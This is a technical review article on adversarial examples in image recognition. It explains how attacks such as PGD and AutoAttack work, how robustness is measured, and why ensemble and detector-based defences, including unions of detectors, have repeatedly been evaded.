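# Ensemble and detector-based defences against adversarial examples in image recognition

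## Adversarial examples, transfer between models and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image recognition, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. A photograph of a horse still looks like a horse, but the network labels it a truck, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and researchers have proposed defences ever since. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and said it was often unclear which defences worked and which only made the usual attacks look weak.

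Most defences try to harden a single network, but ensembles and detectors take different approaches. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, called its base networks, in the hope that an image that fools one will not fool the rest. A detector is an extra component that scores how likely an input is to be adversarial, so that the system can flag or refuse the image. Whether either approach helps depends largely on how attacks find their images and how often an attack on one network also works on another. Measured performance also depends on the attack used in the test, because a defence can do very well against a weak attack and still be useless against a strong one.

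### How an attack finds its image

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probability of class *c* is e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_j). For example, if a network with three classes gives logits of 4, 2 and 1 to horse, deer and truck, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The gap between the top two probabilities, here 73 percentage points, is the confidence margin.

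Engineers train a network using a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the horse above, the loss is 0.17, and it would rise to 2.3 if the probability of "horse" fell to 10%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

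The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Without a limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a picture of a different object. The most common version, the ℓ∞ budget, caps the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. Each change is small, but the attacker may change every value at once, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 of them.

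The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the rule for the perturbation δ at step *t* as, in slightly simplified notation:

δ_t = proj( δ_(t−1) + α · sign(∇L) )

The attack starts from a small random perturbation inside the budget. It then computes the gradient ∇L, which shows the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection, "proj", then brings any value outside the budget back to its limit. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 with a random perturbation of +3, a step of 2 and a budget of 8. If the gradient stays positive, the perturbation grows to +5, then +7, then +9, which the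 projection cuts to +8. Changing one pixel value this way has almost no effect on the prediction, but the changes to thousands of values all push the loss in the same direction. A one-step version takes less computation and is generally weaker.

### What the attacker knows, and why transfer matters

PGD uses the gradient, which can't be computed without the network's weights. A white-box attacker has full access to the defended model. A black-box attacker has no access to its internals and can at most submit images and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might, for instance, have the classifier's weights but not know that a detector is also in use.

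Szegedy and colleagues found that many of the images they made to fool one network also fooled networks with a different architecture, and even networks trained on a separate portion of the training data. Because of this property, called transferability, a black-box attacker can train or download a surrogate model that does roughly the same job as the target, run PGD on the surrogate, where every gradient is available, and send the result to the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that images from multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than images from single-step attacks. A plausible explanation is that the extra steps fit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share.

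Whether an ensemble is worth building also depends on how often attacks transfer between its members. Consider three networks that each misclassify 30% of the same set of attacked images, with the final label decided by majority vote. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.3³ = 2.7% of images, and exactly two fail on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%. The vote therefore fails on 21.6%, and with five such networks it would fail on about 16%. If the three networks all fail on the same images, the vote fails on 30%, and the two extra networks give no benefit. The vote can even do worse than a single network. If 15% of the images fool only networks A and B, another 15% fool only A and C, and another 15% fool only B and C, each network still fails on 30%, but the vote fails on 45%.

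It is natural to assume that networks make accidental errors independently, but that assumption is much less safe here because the attacker picks the images. With white-box access, the attacker can treat the average of the three networks' probabilities as the output of one large network and run PGD on it to search for a perturbation that fools most of them at once. The ensemble improves robustness only if such shared perturbations are rare within the perturbation budget or hard to find.

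### Adversarial training and its price

Any ensemble or detector has to compete with a defence that works on one network. Adversarial training makes attacks part of the training itself. For each batch of images, the training program runs an attack against the network as it currently stands, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of the worst loss an attacker can reach:

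min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and *f* the network. PGD approximates the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly.

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their networks scored better on adversarial examples than on clean images, because the single-step attack used the correct label to compute its perturbation and the networks had learnt to exploit the traces this left. The networks also withstood only single-step attacks. Later work trained against multi-step PGD, which is stronger but needs much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

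The method also needs a lot of data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. With only the original training images, the network classified 56.9% of test images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images came from a generative model, the figure was 73.8%. Although researchers usually treat CIFAR-10 as a toy problem, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to train their best network for it.

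Making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. The size of the drop is hard to tell from most papers because they report the robust network's clean accuracy but not an ordinary network's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy is lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 gap barely changes.

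The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 do better than the average, with a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier of any kind. That is still a large loss for a system that will see very few attacks and many ordinary photographs. It is one reason researchers remain interested in ensembles and detectors, which can add protection around an accurate network without replacing it. The model with the smallest loss of clean accuracy on Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list is a hybrid of a robust and a non-robust network.

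### Measuring robust accuracy

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. This is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the robust accuracy the model seems to achieve.

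So a robustness score measures the attacker's skill as well as the defence. PGD has settings, such as the step size and the number of steps, and defenders who choose them badly will flatter their own model. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes the choice. It is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and climbs the cross-entropy loss.
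- The same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the correct class's logit and its strongest rival and divides it by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

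The second attack uses a ratio so that it does not depend on the scale of a network's logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the softmax probability of the top class then rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes, so ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow. The ratio stays the same, so the scaling does not affect the second attack.

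AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. For networks with plain adversarial training, it is only slightly stronger than a long PGD run, by about one percentage point according to Bartoldson and colleagues. A much larger difference suggests that something about the defence is interfering with the search for adversarial examples.

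RobustBench, a public leaderboard maintained by Croce and colleagues, independently runs AutoAttack on submitted models. It accepts only models that have generally nonzero gradients with respect to the image, involve no randomness in their output, and do not solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. The maintainers argue that defences that break these conditions often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test handles them reliably. Ordinary ensembles qualify, and two hybrids that average an accurate network with a robust one rank in the top ten for CIFAR-10. The ban on randomness excludes systems that classify copies of an image with random noise added. The leaderboard also has no obvious place for systems that refuse to classify some images, because models are expected to assign a class to every image.

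### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

In gradient masking, a defence's gradients mislead the attack's search, so the model looks robust when it is not. Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, but PGD misses them because the gradients point in the wrong direction or are zero. Examples appear near the bottom of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, where four published defences, two of them from major conferences, classify between 0% and 1.35% of images correctly under AutoAttack, despite clean accuracies of 89% to 94%.

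AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence took an existing robust network and added a block that solves a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the modified network's accuracy was 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for the original. Adversarial examples made on the original network and transferred to the modified one reduced its accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's score. In principle a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a transfer attack that finds adversarial examples a white-box attack missed is a well-known sign of gradient masking. Here the added block had spoiled the modified network's gradients, but the attack could use those of the original network.

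MeanSparse, a method from 2024, shows the same pattern less dramatically. It adds an operator to an already trained robust network to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, apparently a new record. The evaluators then used BPDA, which runs the model unchanged in the forward pass but replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and the score fell to 73.10%. Another CIFAR-10 network scored 71.07% without the operator, 72.08% with it and 68.94% under BPDA. The corresponding scores on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table were 42.66%, 44.78% and 42.25%. In all three cases, the modified network scored slightly lower under the better attack than the original.

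Both of these are adaptive attacks, designed for a particular defence by someone who knew how it worked. AutoAttack is fixed in advance, so it cannot be tailored in this way. Against a detector, for example, it would look for images that fool the classifier and ignore the detector's score, whereas an adaptive attacker would search for images that fool both. However, the result of an adaptive attack depends on the ingenuity and patience of whoever designs it. Croce and colleagues observe that several defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks were later broken by better ones. RobustBench treats the two kinds of test as complementary and lists, next to each AutoAttack score, the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. For defences more complicated than a single network, that second figure, where it exists, is the more reliable of the two.

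### The best single models

An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The best-known early success of adversarial training, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in 2018, classifies 44.04% of attacked images correctly. The top score had reached 66.56% by March 2021 and rose to 73.71% in 2024 with a network by Bartoldson and colleagues. That network still led in April 2026, partly because the leaderboard was no longer gaining new models. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024.

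Wu and colleagues report higher scores that are not on the leaderboard. They replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained it for much longer. Their figures appear to be the highest published for the two CIFAR datasets. The figures come from AutoAttack alone, though the model is a plain network with adversarial training and no added component likely to mask gradients.

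The ImageNet results are less clear. Bunzel lists a MeanSparse model as the leaderboard's top entry, with 62.12% robust accuracy, again under AutoAttack alone. That figure is probably too high, given what happened to MeanSparse on the CIFAR datasets. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports about 71% for a far larger network trained on web-scale data.

| Dataset and budget | Top of the leaderboard | Higher published score |
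|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% robust, 93.68% clean | 74.97% robust, 95.76% clean (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% robust, 75.22% clean | 44.07% robust, 82.45% clean (Wu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% robust, 78.80% clean (Bunzel) | about 71% robust (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*) |

A perfect score may not be possible on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs, varying the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data, and the curves level off near 90%. They also showed people the images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated human accuracy at about 90% too, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like the objects named in their labels. On images this small, the budget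 is sometimes enough to turn a horse into something a person would not call a horse. By their estimate, reaching the human level by scaling up current methods would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

The perturbation budget is also narrow because it covers only small changes to existing photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) instead used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed sharply. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. When the search for pictures targeted a given classifier, that classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. This is partly because the search was looking for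 that classifier's mistakes. But 17 other robust models not used to make the pictures agreed with the participants only 67.3% of the time, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

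## Joining several detectors together

Detecting an attacked image seems easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector only has to flag the image as suspicious, not recover its correct label. The system can then refuse to answer, ask a person or, in some designs, give more weight to a more robust network. Joining several detectors together might help because one can catch an attack that another misses if they rely on different features. It does not help if an attacker can find a single perturbation that evades them all.

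### A detector attached to the classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small neural network to an ordinary image classifier. This detector takes features from one of the classifier's intermediate layers and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. The researchers first trained the classifier on clean images and froze its weights. They then ran an attack on every training image, which gave them equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and trained the detector to tell the two apart. The classifier's predictions stayed the same, so the detector's only drawback on clean images was false alarms.

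The detector did well against attacks that were not designed to evade it. On a CIFAR-10 test set that was half clean and half adversarial, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that pushed it below 10%. It also worked against attacks similar to or weaker than the one in its training data, but a detector trained on a weak one-step attack did not work well against stronger ones.

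The same researchers then designed an attack on the classifier and the detector together. Each step moves the image by

α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇L_cls) + σ · sign(∇L_det) ]

Here L_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and L_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". Raising L_det makes the detector less likely to flag the image. The weight σ balances the two losses, so the attack uses only L_cls when σ is 0 and only L_det when σ is 1. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a perturbation budget of only 1/255, the detector did little better than chance while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

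They responded with a form of adversarial training for detectors. During training, they generated new attacks of this kind against the current detector, choosing σ at random. This improved the detector, which was then right more than 70% of the time at every σ they tried. But it was still wrong on up to three images in ten, even though the perturbation budget was 1/255 rather than the usual 8/255.

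### Putting the detector in the attacker's loss

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten detectors from seven recent papers, including the one above, and evaded all ten. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works, so a good defence is one that forces the attacker to make a large change. They measured the change by its ℓ2 distance: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack minimises

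‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one. The penalty ℓ falls as the logit of the attacker's chosen label overtakes its strongest rival. The constant *c* sets how much the attack cares about the label compared with the distance, and the attacker finds a good value by trial.

This attack weakened detection considerably even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector of Metzen and colleagues and confirmed that it caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images, too many for it to be of much use.

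An attacker who knows about the detector can add it to the loss, but the obvious ways of doing so often fail. If the detector's part of the loss is thousands of times larger or smaller than the classifier's, no value of *c* balances the two. Carlini and Wagner therefore merged the two networks into one classifier, *G*, with an extra class for adversarial images. For the *N* real classes, *G* keeps the original logits *Z*. The logit of the extra class is

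G(x)_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) · max_j Z(x)_j

where *D* is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the logits for horse, deer and truck are 4, 2 and 1. If *D* is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 4 = 6 and wins. If *D* is −0.5, it gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and "horse" wins as before. The attacker can now run an ordinary attack on *G* and aim for any real class except the correct one. Every success fools the classifier and evades the detector at once.

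This attack completely defeated the detector attached to the intermediate layers. The average distance to an adversarial example rose 34%, from 0.169 without the detector to 0.227 with it, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals. The attacker did not need the detector's weights. When Carlini and Wagner trained two such detectors on separate halves of the data, 84% of the examples that evaded one also evaded the other. Larger perturbations raised the figure to 98%.

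One of the ten detectors was harder for Carlini and Wagner to defeat. It ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off (dropout) and flagged images on which the outputs varied a lot. The attack on *G* failed against this detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the detector partly withstood a white-box attacker. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the badly scaled loss. They fixed the random choices to get a set of ordinary networks, added up the attacker's loss over all of them, and succeeded on 98% of images. The required distance on CIFAR-10 was about five times that for the undefended network, by far the largest increase on that dataset, but people still could not see the change.

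Some detectors relied on signals that turned out to be peculiar to one dataset. One detector looked for unusual pixel patterns and worked on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The border of an MNIST image is almost always pure black, and the usual attacks left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the signal disappeared. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid producing the signal by restricting which patterns the attack changed.

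### A union of three detectors

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) examined whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker with full knowledge of each. Other researchers had designed two of these, with components meant to work together. He, Wei and colleagues built the third as a union of unrelated detectors.

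The first combined defence, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the three outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so each should catch attacks that the other misses. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.214 with no defence, 0.945 with colour reduction alone, 0.205 with smoothing alone and 0.601 with the full detector. The full detector thus appeared easier to beat than colour reduction alone. However, an attack only gives an upper limit on the distance needed, so the search against colour reduction may just have been poor. Colour reduction removes the gradient, so the attackers had to rely on chance to find images that remained adversarial after it.

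The second package detects adversarial examples by checking whether classifiers disagree. For MNIST, it consists of one network that covers all ten digits and 20 specialists that each cover a subset, chosen from the digits that attacks most often confuse. If the networks disagree about an image, the system has low confidence and can reject it. To attack this system, He and colleagues added up the attack losses of all the networks that covered the target digit. For every test image, they found a version that all of those networks labelled as the same wrong digit. The average distance from the original image was 2.50, 81% more than a single network required.

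For the union, they chose three detectors that nobody had designed to work together:

- a separate network that examines the raw pixels;
- the detector of Metzen and colleagues, which uses intermediate features;
- a density estimate, which compares the features in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the same class and flags images that lie far from them.

The system flags an image if any of the three detectors does. The combined detector's logit is the largest of the three individual logits, D = max(D₁, D₂, D₃), which is positive whenever at least one of them is. He and colleagues put this *D* into the merged classifier *G* and attacked *G* as before. If the attack makes *G* output a wrong real class, all three detectors have accepted the image.

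On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.11 for the classifier alone and 0.18 with all three detectors, an increase of about 60%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, these distances are changes of about 0.5 and 0.8 brightness steps per value, on a scale of 255. Combining the detectors made the attack harder, but the changes to the image were still far too small to notice.

Warren He and colleagues suspected that transferability was helping the attacker. To check, they made adversarial examples against one detector at a time and counted how many also evaded the others.

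| Examples made to evade | Also evade the pixel network | Also evade the feature network | Also evade the density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Feature network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density estimate | 21% | 18% | – |

Their table only partly supports their conclusion that examples that fool one detector often fool the others. Almost all of the examples evade the density estimate, but that detector hardly works on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found that it rated the adversarial example as more natural than the original image 80% of the time. Only about half of the examples that fool one of the two network detectors also fool the other, and examples made against the density estimate evade the network detectors only about a fifth of the time. An attacker who prepared for one detector would therefore often have been caught by another. The union failed mainly because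 the attacker did not have to rely on transfer and could search from the start for a single perturbation that all three detectors would accept.

A union also produces more false alarms. If each of three detectors flags 5% of clean images and their mistakes are independent, the union flags 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. To bring the union's rate back to 5%, the defender would have to make each detector less sensitive, which makes each one easier to evade.

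### Retraining the detector against its attacker

In the attacks described so far, the defender did not respond to the attacker. A defender could perhaps collect the examples that evade a detector, retrain it on them, and repeat until the attacker can no longer evade it. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tested this in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, using a detector presented at a leading machine-learning conference that year.

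Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. With the usual adversarial examples, noise partly undoes the attack and the logits drift back towards the correct class. The logits of clean images show no such drift. Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 while flagging 1% of clean images. Hosseini and colleagues recorded the average logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise, and made adversarial examples whose logits matched those averages. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these examples, even when they allowed it to flag 5% of clean images.

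They next replaced the statistical test with a small neural network that received the same logits, and trained it on these new examples. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% when the attacker added the network's output to the loss. Finally, they ran 25 rounds of attacking the detector and training it further, each time on 1,000 examples from the attack and 1,000 clean images. The final detector caught 83.1% of the examples that only imitated clean logits, but 2.9% of those from a fresh attack on the detector itself, which is fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of all images at random.

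This seems to contradict the result of Metzen and colleagues, whose retrained detector kept its accuracy above 70%. The two tests differ in ways that favour the earlier detector. Hosseini and colleagues allowed a perturbation of 8/255, eight times as large as in the earlier test, and their detector received only the ten logits and their averages under noise. An attacker can easily imitate these 20 numbers. The experiment is strong evidence that logits cannot separate clean from adversarial images, but weaker evidence about detectors that use richer features, which retraining may improve more.

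### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Each of these attacks broke particular detectors, which left open the possibility that a new one would withstand attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved a result that applies to all detectors, including unions and averages of them, because it does not depend on how a detector works internally.

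In the theorem, a detector is the whole system, which outputs either a label or a rejection. It is robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* itself correctly and, for every image within ε of *x*, outputs either the correct label or a rejection. The theorem says that anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2. For an input *x̂*, which may be an attacked image, the classifier works as follows:

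1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it outputs a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all the images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose the detector accepts *x* and never gives a wrong label within ε of it, and the attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2 to get *x̂*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, the label is correct, since *x̂* is within ε of *x*. If it rejects *x̂*, the search in step 2 will find an image the detector accepts, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x̂*. The search may find some other image *x′* first, but *x′* is also within ε/2 of *x̂*, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of *x* and its label is correct too. A detector that is robust at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is robust at 4/255 on at least as large a share of images.

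The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender encodes each bit by repeating it three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since two flips never turn one codeword into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an attacked image *x̂* within ε of *x* and gave it a wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of *x̂* would then have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between *x̂* and *x*. But that midpoint is also within ε/2 of *x*, where a robust classifier gives the right label. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's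 robust accuracy.

Neither construction is practical, because step 2 requires searching a space with thousands of dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts, and no known method can do that reliably in a reasonable time. Tramèr proposed using the theorem to check published claims. A claim about a detector implies that a certain classifier exists, and researchers know much more about how robust a classifier can be than about how robust a detector can be.

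He applied the check to 14 published detectors. For most of them he estimated the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting three kinds of error from 100%: clean images that the detector flagged, attacks that it missed, and clean images that the classifier got wrong. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. In 12 of the 14 cases, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known, by between 2 and 74 percentage points, yet none of those 12 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

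Most of those papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. One paper did test an adaptive attack and reported good results on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so a competent attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

The reduction does not prove that any of the 12 claims is false. The slow classifiers might exist if a great deal of computation could be turned into robustness. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness, and the construction uses no extra data. That is a judgement about what researchers currently know how to do, and the theorem does not establish it. The reduction also does not apply to every attack, because it needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual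 measure of the size of an adversarial sticker or patch does not obey it.

Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that a detector works. The noise test that Hosseini and colleagues broke was one of the two detectors that passed, because its reported results implied 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% of the best classifier. Its true detection rate was near zero, which Tramèr's method could not have revealed.

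The factor of two also leaves room for detectors to outperform classifiers at the same perturbation size. At the time, classifiers reached 79% at 4/255, so a detector could in principle have reached 79% at 8/255, where the best classifier on the public leaderboard scored about 67%. Certified defences, whose figures are mathematically guaranteed, fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier achieved 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255. The option to reject inputs thus seems to roughly double the perturbation budget a model can withstand at a given level of robustness.

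### The case for combining detectors

Researchers have continued to combine detectors, with results that look good as long as the attacker ignores the detectors. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) combines three in a system called ENAD. All three measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary training images. The first uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features normally vary together. The second estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around the image, and the third draws a boundary around the normal features. Each detector gives a score at several layers of the network, and a logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the scores into a probability that the image is adversarial.

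ENAD joins three detectors because a substantial number of adversarial examples caught by one escaped another. The tests covered two networks, three datasets and four standard attacks, or 24 settings in all. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one, where 50% is chance. ENAD was the best or joint best in 22 settings. Its gains were largest where the single detectors performed poorly. For one CIFAR-10 network under the DeepFool attack, the best single detector scored 85.2% and ENAD scored 89.4%.

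Much of this advantage depended on knowing the attack in advance. In a second test, Craighero and colleagues tuned everything on a simple one-step attack and then used three others. ENAD had the highest AUROC in only seven of 18 settings, while the boundary detector alone had the highest in nine. In one case ENAD scored 60.3% and the Mahalanobis detector alone scored 98.1%. A regression fitted to one attack can give too much weight to the wrong scores when the attack changes.

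None of these attacks targeted the detectors. Craighero et al. left that to future work, but expected the three detectors to be hard to fool at once because they differ from each other. He et al. had tested the same idea with other detectors four years earlier and found that it did not hold. Earlier versions of two of ENAD's detectors are also among the 12 whose results Tramèr found implausibly good.

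The most impressive recent figures come from *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, November 2026). The system protects CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the class name whose text description fits it best. Three small detectors use features from CLIP's layers, and the system averages their scores. If the average exceeds a threshold, a support vector machine, which separates clean from adversarial features with a flat boundary, provides a second check. The system flags an image only if both checks find it adversarial. Requiring both, rather than either as in a union, is meant to reduce false alarms.

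On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 3/255, VoteAlign caught 3,065 of 3,066 successful attacks from a 40-step PGD (99.97%), while the strongest rival caught 95.56%. VoteAlign wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images and the rival 89. VoteAlign also caught every successful attack from AutoAttack. Against one of AutoAttack's components run separately, VoteAlign caught 99.48% of successful attacks and the rival 59.08%.

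In ten repeated trainings, the second check removed 62% of the false alarms that the average alone would have raised, while the number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 per run. Averaging three detectors helps much less. When Wan and Yang replaced the three with a single network and kept the second check, the detection rate fell from 99.96% to 99.93%, a difference of about one image in 3,066, and there was one fewer false alarm.

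Wan and Yang generated the adversarial examples with full access to CLIP but made no attempt to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the design could follow the gradients through all of its parts, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017. Because the system needs two positive checks to flag an image, that attacker would also have to defeat only one of them. VoteAlign's claim is plausible by Tramèr's check. The 3,066 successful attacks came from 5,000 source images, so near-perfect detection would imply a classifier with roughly 61% robust accuracy at 1.5/255, and existing ImageNet classifiers score about as well at 4/255. However, the claim has not been tested against the most important attackers, those who know the detector's design.

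The detector in *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), from the previous month, shows how much the choice of attacker affects the results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far wanted to reuse it after replacing the classifier it protects, and tested it only with attacks that targeted both the detector and the classifier. Averaged over three datasets of small images and four attacks at 8/255, its AUROC was 87.7%. At a fixed threshold it was right 71% of the time, far below VoteAlign's figures, although the datasets and budgets also differ. These results may still be optimistic, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for stronger adaptive attacks. Their attacks always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, whereas the attack by Metzen and colleagues reduced a detector to chance only at certain weights.

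## Rejecting an image when two confidence scores disagree

Every image classifier already produces a confidence score, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Confidence tends to be higher when the prediction is right, so a classifier could reject any image it classifies with confidence below a threshold. This works well on ordinary photographs but can fail completely under attack, because the attacker can raise the confidence as well as change the label. Several defences therefore check the confidence against another score that is meant to be harder to fake.

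### Why confidence alone fails

An attack can keep raising the probability of a wrong class after that class becomes the most probable. PGD continues until it runs out of steps, by which time the wrong class may have a probability of 99%. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They set the rejection threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images and computed accuracy on the images that remained. On clean images, rejection raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.4% to 98.4%. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 0.22% without rejection and 0.18% with it.

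An attacker can also target the confidence score. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested such an attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A confidence threshold that rejected 5% of clean images caught 0.5% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier. The AUROC for confidence was 2.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than clean ones.

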